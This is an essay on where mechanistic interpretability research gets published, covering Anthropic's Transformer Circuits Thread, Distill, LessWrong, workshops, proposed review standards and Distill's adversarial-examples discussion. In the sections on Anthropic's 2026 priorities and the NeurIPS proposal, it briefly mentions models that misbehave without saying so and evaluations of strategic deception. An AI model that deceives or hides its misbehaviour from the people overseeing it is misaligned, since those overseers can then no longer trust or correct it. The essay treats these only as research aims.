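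The first batch, in December 2021, already contained several kinds of material. A set of exercises and some recorded talks appeared on 17 December. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first full paper, followed on 22 December, along with a note about Garcon, the team's software for looking inside large models. A link to PySvelte, a code library for making interactive diagrams, was added the next day. Distill's policy had allowed for datasets and tools, but the journal would almost certainly not have accepted unedited talks.

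In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the researchers acknowledged that they had done little to check the talks. They asked viewers to treat the videos like presentations of early results at a research group meeting and warned that "errors are very possible". Their thinking developed during recording, and they noted that the paper had superseded the first couple of videos.

In May 2023 the team began a regular series in this informal style, the *Circuits Updates*. Each edition collects short notes on work in progress and on minor points the team doesn't expect to write up. In the standard introduction, the team asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague talking "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". The January 2024 edition includes a separate warning about one set of results, a list of features found in a small language model, including one for email spam and one for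 descriptions of violence. The team had looked for features relevant to safety, so the list was not a random sample, and they were only moderately confident in the labels. They suggested reading the list like a biologist's field notes.

The same edition shows why such warnings are needed. Interpretability researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of the autoencoder's units never become active, which wastes computing power. The team described a technique called "ghost grads" for reviving them and reported that it worked significantly better than its earlier method. By March 2024 the team had changed its view of the technique, and a line above the original note now directs readers to the later update. The correction was quick and easy to find, but anyone who had adopted the technique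 in January had relied on a result that lasted about two months.

The team corrected an omission of related work even faster. On 29 April 2025 it published a note on features that are active across a large fraction of all text. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the early Thread papers who now works at Google DeepMind, told the team about two recent papers on the same subject. On 2 May the team added an acknowledgement and a comparison with both papers. Peer reviewers are supposed to catch such omissions before publication, but journal review takes far longer than three days.

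The feed of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* has 54 entries from December 2021 to July 2026, excluding the link to the Distill series, and 19 of them are notes titled *Circuits Updates*. The number of new entries grew from four in 2022 to seven in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The team describes several other entries as "preliminary" or "informal" notes, and two from 2025 are links to articles on Anthropic's alignment blog. There are therefore far fewer papers than entries. The researchers also used the thread format to publish results too small or too uncertain for an article, a use that Distill barely had time to explore.

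Anthropic also publishes versions of its larger papers for people who won't read the originals. Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of one of two linked papers from March 2025, said in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that one paper covered the methods and the other the findings, while a blog post and a two-minute video served a wider audience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* came out on 6 July 2026 with a popular summary, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Anthropic also hosts responses it invited from experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Distill's founders wanted one article to reach both specialists and newcomers, whereas Anthropic writes several, and the one on the Thread is now often the most technical.

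### Months ahead of arXiv

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" shows how the site changed the order of publication. An attention head is a part of a transformer that draws on earlier text, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If the word B followed the word A earlier, the head raises the chance of B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's tendency to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones. Their six lines of evidence were causal and strong for small models made up entirely of attention layers, but only correlational for larger models.

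The paper appeared on the Thread on 8 March 2022. That evening, Quintin Pope emailed a reading group at Oregon State University to say that it would discuss the paper on Friday. In the messages collected as Pope (2022), *AI Alignment Reading Group*, he recommended the paper as empirical and very well explained. The arXiv version followed in September, about six months after the group met.

By then people in the field already knew the paper, so arXiv served as an archive for it. Researchers who relied on arXiv to keep up, as many in machine learning do, would have learned of the paper half a year late. Nor was the paper peer reviewed in that time. Distill estimated that an article needed at most about four months to get through its editors and reviewers, so if the journal had still been open, a paper submitted in March could have been reviewed and published there before the preprint came out.

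### Where other organisations publish

Ameisen traced the field's history from Olah's blog to Distill and then, "for anthropic", to the Thread. That last step applies only to Anthropic, since no other company adopted the Thread as its venue. Some of the main groups don't rely on a company website at all.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts progress updates on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and on its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted there in December 2025 by Nanda and seven co-authors, announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly. The forums have no reviewers who decide what appears, but DeepMind doesn't own them, and readers can reply directly below a post. In those respects they come closer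 than the Thread to the neutral venue that Distill's editors wanted.

OpenAI mixes the two approaches. In November 2025, its researchers put the paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the company's servers. leogao (2025), an OpenAI researcher who posts under that username, announced it on the Alignment Forum with a short summary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each part therefore connects to few others, which makes it easier for a person to trace a circuit. The team also released the models' weights and code for displaying the circuits.

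Transluce, a research lab founded by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, has published at least one major paper the conventional way, through a peer-reviewed conference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Steinhardt and Schwettmann, argued that a language model's individual neurons are as good as the features of a sparse autoencoder for describing its computations with few parts. They posted the preprint on arXiv on 30 January 2026 and revised it on 11 June. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also accepted the paper, and they presented it there that year.

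Anthropic's researchers also publish in peer-reviewed venues. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), which describes a software library for finding circuits, appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the first author, Michael Hanna, was at the University of Amsterdam. This is only one case, but it fits the editors' point about home turf, since a joint paper with a university researcher went to a venue that belonged to neither institution.

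The division isn't strict even for work done entirely within Anthropic's programmes. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The Thread has a single paragraph of explanation, but the full write-up is on LessWrong, the code is on GitHub, and a demonstration runs on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models. One of the improvements came from an earlier LessWrong post, so work on the lens had moved from the Thread to LessWrong and back in about three months.

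### The neuron debate of 2026

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how publishing on company websites works when researchers disagree about something basic. *Zoom In* had used a car detector spread across neurons that detect dogs as its main example of superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. Partly because of this example, many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders.

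In October 2026 Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He and Olah had found the circuit in 2019, and he now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the supposedly hidden car. It was the only such circuit they had shown, and as far as he knows nobody has published another. He attributes much of the confusion in the old vision network to flaws in its design, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret once ordinary improvements fix those flaws. He tentatively estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

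Cammarata now works at Goodfire and published the essay on its own site under the company's web address. Of the current examples, this is the closest to what Ha did. Cammarata labelled it an informal essay and a "working hypothesis". He also mentions that early reviewers wanted a rough overall figure after he had removed it. The essay corrects a well-known Distill article that he co-wrote, but it appeared elsewhere because the journal had published nothing for five years.

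The technical evidence for the October essay came on 10 November, when Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) on its main site. The paper came with a browsable atlas of neurons, a PDF, a statement of contributions and a ready-made citation that names Goodfire as the publisher. Readers of the essay had to wait several weeks to examine the methods in detail. A journal would normally have required the methods before publishing the essay.

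On 23 November Anthropic published a related study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), on its Alignment Science Blog rather than on the Thread. Jasmine Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to a model's output, and used the Jacobian lens to put those contributions into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The texts that activate one neuron in an open-weight model from Meta seem unrelated, since some refer to a password-cracking program and others to the writer of the fourth Gospel, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

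Five days later, inneratom-ai (2026) posted a partial challenge on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which linked to another self-published site. It tested 23 models, whereas Goodfire's sparsity figures had all come from one. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but the number of neurons needed still rose, about twentyfold between the smallest and largest models in one family.

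Within two months the field had a bold claim, its supporting evidence, a related result from a rival company and an outside test, and nobody had to accept any of them for publication. Arora and colleagues had made part of the case for neurons months earlier, on arXiv and at a conference. Self-publication was much faster here than Distill's reviewing could have been. But a reader has to find five documents on five sites and work out how they relate, with no editor to connect them. Distill's discussion articles made those connections on a single page.

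### Whether the hiatus caused the shift

The researchers wrote on the home page that they started the new site because of the hiatus. The main contributors to the first paper said it came out of about a year of conversation and experiment, so they had begun while Distill was still open and may well have expected to publish there.

Olah had helped write the essay that announced the hiatus and recommended self-publication, so the hiatus wasn't an outside event that forced him to look for an alternative. His team self-published five months later. Burnout and a loss of faith in journals explain both decisions better than either decision explains the other.

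The editors also allowed published threads to add new articles during the hiatus, and a series on circuits in language models could reasonably have continued the one on circuits in vision models. The team built a new site instead, perhaps because it seemed improper to keep using a journal that was closed to everyone else, or perhaps because the team wanted control.

*A Mathematical Framework* would probably have gone to Distill if the journal had been operating normally in December 2021. Olah's change of employer doesn't explain much about where the paper appeared, because working for an AI company had never stopped anyone from publishing in Distill. Olah had written for the journal while at Google and continued to at OpenAI. The Wikipedia article *Distill (journal)* lists its three editors-in-chief as working at Google Brain, OpenAI and MIT.

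Most of the later work probably would not have appeared in Distill even if the journal had stayed open. In 2025 Anthropic's team posted roughly twice as many entries on the Transformer Circuits Thread as Distill had published in either 2019 or 2021, and Distill's editors would not have wanted a few paragraphs about a technique that might be abandoned within months. A company with a growing team and a stream of small results would have wanted its own outlet anyway, much as Google had its research blog. Google had published interpretability work there before Distill existed, including "Inceptionism", which Olah co-wrote.

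The effect of the hiatus is harder to detect at other organisations. DeepMind's team writes for a forum, and OpenAI would surely have had a research website anyway. Goodfire has the clearest link to Distill, through Cammarata, who helped write the case for self-publication and has now followed it at two companies. His 2023 project at OpenAI, which used a language model to explain neurons, also named the company as its publisher. His example is some evidence that the editors' change of mind mattered beyond Anthropic, but because he worked for AI companies throughout, it doesn't show what a university researcher would have done.

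Anthropic's ownership has had a more visible effect on the Thread's subject matter. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and investigating past incidents. Lindsey gives sensible reasons, including that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But the Thread began as a project to reverse engineer transformers into programs a person could understand, and its contents will now change with the team's plans. A researcher elsewhere who still wants to pursue the original project can't submit the results to it.

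## The case for an independent venue and the attempts to run one

Anthropic employs the researchers who write for the Transformer Circuits Thread, runs the site, and owns the Claude models that many of their papers study. Because Anthropic sells Claude, it benefits when a researcher finds that a new method explains Claude well, and a researcher whose method fails has less reason to spend another month writing it up. The published papers can therefore make the methods look better than they are, even if nobody lies. People who want an independent venue think someone who doesn't employ, fund or publish the authors should judge the work before others rely on it.

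An outside editor can't see the abandoned projects either, but can ask why a paper shows only four examples, demand the obvious comparison, and reject the paper if the authors won't provide it. A colleague can ask for the same things but usually can't refuse to publish.

Critics made this argument against Distill three years before it closed.

### Kent Anderson's complaint about Distill

In June 2018 Kent Anderson, a former publisher of *Science*, asked whether Google had become a journal publisher. He was writing on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing that he had founded, and was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". Distill had published ten pieces by then, and Anderson counted 26 authors, 21 of them at Google. He wrote that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. Google owned the web address. Anderson could find no sign that Distill existed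 as a legal entity, and when he emailed the editors and an adviser, nobody answered.

Anderson's figure of 12 is misleading because it counts authorships rather than people. He added six articles by Chris Olah, five by Shan Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, the three editors. His 26 must also count authorships, because the ten articles have only about fifteen different authors. Counted as people, roughly two-thirds of the authors worked at Google and a fifth were editors, which sounds much milder. But counting by article makes his case stronger than he did, since Olah or Carter was an author of seven of the ten.

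Anderson objected to Distill's structure because he thought publishing required "independence from the source for a disinterested evaluation", and he advised the journal to separate itself from the company where its editors worked. He did not point to an error in any article, or to an editor's paper that a stricter journal would have refused. He also guessed that Google kept its distance from the journal to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities, but he offered little evidence.

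Two readers' comments below the post are more useful than the guesswork. One reader was helping an author with a plagiarism claim against another technology company's house journal. The reader said that the journal had apparently vanished, that it had never given proper contact details, and that nobody at the company cared. This is a practical reason to want a publisher with someone responsible for complaints. The other reader noted that IBM and Bell Labs had run house journals for years. Anderson replied that those journals carried the company's name and that Google was being less transparent. By that standard, the Thread is more transparent than Distill was, because Anthropic's name is at the top of its home page.

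Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, answered that people already took Distill seriously and that the publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. He was probably right about the journal's reputation, but a respected journal can still have a conflict of interest.

In August 2018 the editors addressed the problem with a rule that assigned their own articles to an outside acting editor. They were already revising their review process when Anderson wrote, so his post may have had little to do with the rule. Under Distill's submission guide, the acting editor would also be named publicly if the article appeared, and editors had to disclose earlier relationships with authors. The rule's weakness was that Distill's own editors chose the acting editor, who then had to judge a colleague of the people who had invited them. It still allowed someone outside the editorial team to reject an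 editor's article.

In their 2021 hiatus essay, the editors argued instead that a small group putting excellent articles online for free provides a public good, and that calling the site a journal made the same activity look corrupt. This seems a fair description of how people had treated them, but it is also convenient for the editors. Dropping the word "journal" removes the false impression that the articles come from an open competition, but authors who decide whether to publish their own work have the same interest in the outcome whatever the site is called.

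Distill was therefore never very far from the companies, and the later move to Anthropic's own site was a change of degree.

### Casper's objections to the research

Stephen Casper criticised the papers themselves. Filan (2023) interviewed him about his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", a series of blog posts he wrote as a doctoral student at MIT. Casper valued the research but thought it relied too much on good-looking examples. He noted that the pictures at the top of *Feature Visualization* are easy to read, while typical ones from OpenAI's public collection are much less clear. *Zoom In* selected a few circuits from the enormous number in a network and explained each one, without statistical correction for how many the researchers could have tried. He also objected that researchers kept choosing small artificial tasks, where a person can guess the mechanism in advance, and that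 the field had produced few tools an engineer would choose over the alternatives. He made an exception for the work on curve detectors, which he found thorough enough to leave little doubt.

These objections apply to interpretability papers, and a demanding reviewer could have raised most of them. But both of the papers he singled out for cherry-picking had appeared in Distill. *Zoom In* belonged to the thread, which had looser arrangements, but *Feature Visualization* was an ordinary article in a peer-reviewed journal. Its authors put the pictures for every channel in an appendix, where a suspicious reader could check them, but based their argument on the clear ones. How strict an independent venue is depends on its reviewers, and in 2017 most of the people qualified to review such a paper liked this style of work.

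Casper became more suspicious a year later. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would and wouldn't do. When the paper came out that month, he wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it had "brilliant experiments" throughout but fell short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing" explained the company's approach better than practical safety work did. He meant that the research might be helping Anthropic's image more than it helped safety.

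Casper raised the question of Anthropic's motives only as a concern, and no peer reviewer could settle it. His method was more valuable than the accusation. By committing himself in advance, he gave readers a standard that neither he nor Anthropic could adjust afterwards, and he didn't need a journal to do it. One commenter on Casper (2024) shared some of his concerns but was content for Anthropic to leave certain tests of robustness for later. The commenter added that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments themselves, but not the experiment on a model that large. Because outsiders can't run that experiment, there is reason both to let companies publish such work quickly and to want a sceptic to question them first.

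### Three proposals from 2026

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two papers that had both passed peer review but gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that each was partly right and that their experiments weren't comparable.

They use activation patching, a standard way of looking for a circuit, to explain how this can happen. The researcher runs a network on a prompt it handles correctly and on a corrupted version of the prompt. During the corrupted run, the researcher replaces the activity of one component, k, with its activity from the clean run, and measures how much of the correct behaviour returns. The score for the component is

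Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k replaced) − F(corrupted run),

where F measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. A high score suggests that k is part of the circuit. But the researcher chooses both F and the corruption. Measuring probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, can change which components look most important. A badly chosen corruption can push the network into states it would never normally enter, and the score may then be high for no interesting reason. Even a real effect doesn't show that the circuit needs k. To find out, the researcher has to remove each component in turn and check that the circuit gets worse without it.

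A reader who sees only the final diagram of a circuit can't tell how the researchers made these choices. An expert reviewer could ask, which is an argument for independent review, but reviewers had approved both of the contradictory papers. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a permanent public platform, in addition to peer review, where people post replications, negative results and objections, and gradually turn the useful ones into guidelines. It would resemble a better-organised LessWrong. They prefer this to standards set by "potentially corruptible authorities". Most of them work at Martian, an AI company, so some of the calls for outside checks come from within the industry.

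Navaie (2026), of Lancaster University, proposed a stricter code for the whole field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that ordinary machine learning researchers need to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers often need to show that it won't, even in rare cases or when someone is trying to make it fail. One good demonstration is enough to establish the first claim but is almost no evidence for the second. Navaie therefore asks for published analysis plans, full reporting of negative results, and at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim.

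The evidence that current practice falls short is thin. In a pilot sample of ten papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as about 28%. A bigger problem is that independent replications usually appear after the original paper is published, so a low score was almost inevitable.

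In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of the code's eight principles. One was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first full paper on Anthropic's site. Its scores add up to 5 out of 16. The one paper on robustness to attacks, which had appeared at a major conference, also got 5. Four papers on training models from human preferences, three of them from NeurIPS, averaged 4. All the papers scored poorly, and the self-published one did no worse than the peer-reviewed ones.

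That is weak evidence, since Navaie chose the papers by hand and did most of the scoring. The write-up also describes independent verification as scoring near zero in every group, although the table gives three of the four groups scores between 0.75 and 1. Still, if conference review reliably produced the habits Navaie wants, the exercise should have shown some sign of it.

How much of the code applies to an interpretability paper depends on the paper's claims. For exploratory work, Navaie asks authors only to label conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. The Thread's researchers already do some of this in their lab-meeting notes. Papers that steer research need an analysis plan and materials for replication. Outside verification becomes compulsory when authors claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception, and the full code applies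 when someone uses the result to justify releasing a model. The requirement to disclose any access that outsiders lack seems right for nearly any company paper, and Anthropic's researchers could meet it in a sentence or two.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the conference set rules only for papers claiming that one of the most advanced models is safe enough, adequately protected against misuse, or fit for release. Authors would list each claim and release the materials behind it. If the materials were too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel would examine them. If the panel couldn't see them either, authors could mention the claim as background, but the paper's argument couldn't depend on it. The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI safety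 institutes, none affiliated with the companies, and members wouldn't review papers by anyone they had worked with in the past five years.

Most interpretability papers would be exempt from these proposed rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues exclude purely descriptive results, such as an explanation of how Claude adds two numbers. The rules would cover a paper that recommended releasing a model because its internal activity showed no sign of deception. They would also cover any paper that reports an evaluation of a model's capacity for strategic deception, whatever its conclusion. As Anthropic's team moves towards detecting misbehaviour, the rules could apply to more of its work.

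One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate website can't, and that refusing to let even a confidential panel look would be informative. The legitimacy argument applies only to companies that want what a conference offers, so it doesn't fit interpretability well. Anthropic's team has put its best-known papers on its own site since 2021, and researchers read and cite them anyway.

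### Venues for interactive articles

When Distill's editors stopped taking submissions, they suggested VISxAI as an alternative. VISxAI is a small annual workshop at the main academic conference on data visualisation, and it accepts interactive explanations of AI as web pages. The organisers and their reviewers choose among the submissions, and Google researchers have presented there. The workshop keeps Distill's interactive format and outside selection, but its subject is visual explanation, so a long technical paper on a new kind of circuit would be an awkward fit.

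ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has run a track for blog posts since 2022. The organisers recruit reviewers, who work through OpenReview, a website that many conferences use. The posts are web pages in a layout derived from Distill's template and can include interactive figures. The track has published dozens of posts and is open to company researchers. Most posts explain, test or criticise research that is already out, and authors may not use them to advertise their own or their lab's earlier papers.

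Distill's founders would have seen the blog track as a way to reduce research debt. It rewards explanation, carries a big conference's name, and is a respectable place to publish criticism of a company's paper. But it offers little to a company team that wants to announce its own discovery in an interactive article, as the Circuits group did in Distill.

### Workshops and conferences

Interpretability researchers have had more success in starting workshops. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held at ICML in July 2024. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, its organisers called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy. They accepted papers of up to four or eight pages and offered $1,750 in prizes. They also invited software, datasets, negative results and explanatory pieces. As a model for the explanatory pieces, they pointed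 authors to *A Mathematical Framework*, which Anthropic had put online without prior review by an academic venue. Reviewing was double-blind. The organisers shared Distill's interest in explanation but required authors to use the conference's PDF template rather than Distill's format.

The second workshop took place at NeurIPS in 2025. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had written an interpretability paper to serve as reviewers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the workshop attracted more than 600 people. They proposed the third, for ICML in Seoul in July 2026, partly as a place to argue about whether the field should be pragmatic or ambitious. Company researchers have been involved from the start, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped organise the first workshop.

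None of these workshops formally publishes papers. The 2024 organisers turned away work that had already appeared in a peer-reviewed conference or journal. By 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was open to papers already accepted to the main ICML conference, papers under review at NeurIPS, and unfinished work. The broader policy makes for a better meeting, since people can discuss whatever is most interesting, but it also makes acceptance weaker evidence that a paper has been carefully checked. The founders of the new alignment journal complain in *An Alignment Journal* that workshops filter poorly, are expensive to attend, and give authors no formal publication to help their careers.

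Workshops also have to compete for acceptance each time. ICML (2026) explained that its two workshop chairs selected the workshops without outside reviewers. One chair read each proposal in the first round and eliminated those with any shortcoming, and the two then made the final choices partly on "soft criteria". In its call for proposals, ICML warned that getting a workshop accepted had become much harder than a few years earlier. The criteria include novelty and an emerging topic, which would make it hard to run the same workshop for ten years.

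BlackboxNLP is more stable and has run since 2018, longer than the newer workshops. It grew out of academic research on language, a community partly separate from the one around Distill. Its *Call for Papers* offers double-blind review and permanent publication for papers of up to eight pages, and a two-page format for work in progress. Its *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025. Company researchers also publish there, as Anthropic's did with a paper on their circuit-finding library.

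The big general venues also publish interpretability research. AAAI, another large AI conference, had a special track on alignment in 2025, which filled a 586-page volume of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* opened in 2022, the year after Distill stopped. It takes submissions all year, publishes its reviews on OpenReview, and asks reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports the claims more than whether the claims are exciting. In 2025 it published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field with co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Company researchers are evidently willing to submit at least some kinds of paper to outside review.

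Several groups have kept independent review of interpretability going. They review PDFs, mostly inside institutions that have a supply of reviewers. A conference can ask people who submit papers to review other people's, which gives it thousands of reviewers working to a deadline. Distill published about ten papers in a good year and had no such pool. It also asked its reviewers to assess diagrams and writing as well as the science, which most conference reviewers would have neither the time nor the training to do.

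### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, the most serious attempt at a new specialist journal, opened for invited submissions in September 2026, and its founders planned to open it to everyone in October. They had argued in an early announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, that peer review is a public good in short supply because reviewers get too little for doing it, and their remedy is to pay reviewers.

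Under the sample rates in *An Alignment Journal*, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work. Reviewers could also earn bonuses for speed and for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A competent review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, given that the research often costs $50,000 or more. At that rate, a journal of Distill's size would spend around $30,000 a year on reviewers. The $125,000 that donors gave for Distill's prize would have covered that for about four years, but not the editors' coaching.

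The founders had already tried a cheaper version at a small conference, where review cost about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond afterwards. The founders hadn't yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme. They acknowledge that payment could cause problems. For example, editors might favour their friends, and many government researchers can't accept the money.

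The journal addresses several of Anderson's complaints about Distill. It has eight senior editors and a separate board of advisers, one of whom can hear complaints against the editors. Charitable funds are paying for the first year, with some in-kind help from NTT Research, which belongs to a Japanese telecommunications company. When a reader asked about money from AI companies, someone who appeared to be one of the organisers replied under *An Alignment Journal* that the risk of bias, real or perceived, would outweigh the benefit. They said the journal would have to attach a disclosure to every paper by an employee of the donor, and people would still be suspicious. They were more open to personal donations from current or former employees.

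The journal still has some ties to the companies. Benjamin Van Roy, one of the senior editors, is a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, one of the advisers, works on OpenAI's safety team. Such ties are hard to avoid when so many experts work for a handful of firms, and Distill had the same difficulty in a smaller field. A journal that excluded everyone with a company connection would lose some of its best reviewers. The founders will need a strict rule against editors handling papers from their own company or a direct competitor, which matters more than whether editors have company ties at all.

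The journal's scope is a bigger obstacle for anyone hoping to see Distill replaced. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model disappeared. They will usually reject interpretability results without review if the paper only reports what someone found in a model and makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. *Curve Circuits* would probably have been rejected for this reason, as would much of what Anthropic puts on the Thread, although *A Mathematical Framework* might have had a chance because its algebra applies to a whole class of transformers. The editors have chosen to focus on theory even though the board includes someone who knows interpretability, the senior editor Daniel Murfet, who studies how networks develop their internal structure.

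The Alignment Journal revives part of Distill's format, since its founders design articles for reading in a browser and treat the PDF as secondary. It also requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, whereas Distill was wary of work already published informally. Anthropic's researchers could therefore publish a suitable paper on the Thread the day they finished it, put a copy on arXiv, and still send it to editors outside the company.

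## Whether invited comments do the work of peer review

In 2022, Anthropic's team published comments by outside researchers at the end of two papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team took the idea from Distill and used it as a partial substitute for peer review. How much the team loses by skipping peer review depends on how well peer review works, which conferences have tested on their own review processes.

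### How reliable conference review is

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviewing again. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), one committee in 2021 accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but they agreed on only 99 of them. If they had picked at random, they would have agreed on about 46. This suggests that reviewers could tell better papers from worse ones to some extent, but that many accepted papers also got in partly by luck.

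Huang then used public review scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed 20 to 25% of the time at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The rate showed no clear trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure may be a little higher, because the same method overestimated the consistency of the 2021 NeurIPS reviewers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a cruder measure, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

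Reviewers' comments matter more here than their votes. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate criticisms. A single reviewer raised about 6% of the issues that all suitable reviewers would have raised. Papers that year usually had four reviewers, who together would have found at most a quarter of the issues. Of the criticisms that a reader could check against the reviewed paper, the model judged that the paper clearly refuted 18%. Some of those were probably fair when the reviewers made them, since the model had only the final versions of the papers, which authors could have corrected after review.

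All of this evidence measures agreement, and two committees can agree to accept a paper with a serious mistake in it. Still, invited comments have a fairly modest standard to meet, since peer review consists of a few people who read the paper carefully, notice different things, and seldom have time to rerun an experiment.

### Distill's 2019 discussion article

Distill's editors tried something more thorough on a paper about adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* that networks make these errors because they use faint patterns in images. These patterns, which they named non-robust features, do help to predict the right label, but people can't see them and a tiny change can reverse them. Many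 researchers had regarded adversarial examples as bugs, meaning flaws in the network that better training would remove.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It did far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

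The paper caused a lot of argument online, and Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised a response to it for Distill. They invited comments from people who were already testing the results and from specialists they sought out. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) came out three months after the paper, with six comments and the original group's replies. Some commenters had spent weeks on new experiments. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently replicated the main experiment.

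In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might also contain traces of ordinary, visible features. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues had chosen each image's new label at random. An alteration that pushes a dog towards "cat" could add a faint hint of cat shape, and a network could learn from many such hints. Goh tested this by training a linear model on only ten simple features that were provably robust to small changes. It reached 23.5% accuracy, and Goh concluded that visible features explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. This comparison overstates the effect a little, because guessing among ten classes already gets 10%, though a more complex model might have found more leakage.

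In the other version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog got the label of the next class on the list. This made visible features misleading, because a network that relied on a dog's shape would mislabel every ordinary dog. Goh's linear model scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, while the original network had scored 44%, so he found this version convincing. The original group replied that his concern was valid and was one of their reasons for running this version.

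Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, disputed the title. Adversarial examples made to fool one network usually fool others too, which fits the idea that they rely on real patterns in the data. To make some that didn't fool other networks, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks, then altered each image in small steps that pushed the target network towards the wrong answer while keeping the other ten on the right one. With the standard method, an attack on one network also fooled a newly trained one 52% or 83% of the time, depending on how he measured the size of the alteration. With his method the figures were 0.8% and 1.7%, although the attack still nearly always fooled its target. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, the new network got under 3% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 24% and 33% for standard attacks. These adversarial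 examples were bugs because they contained nothing useful about the class they imitated.

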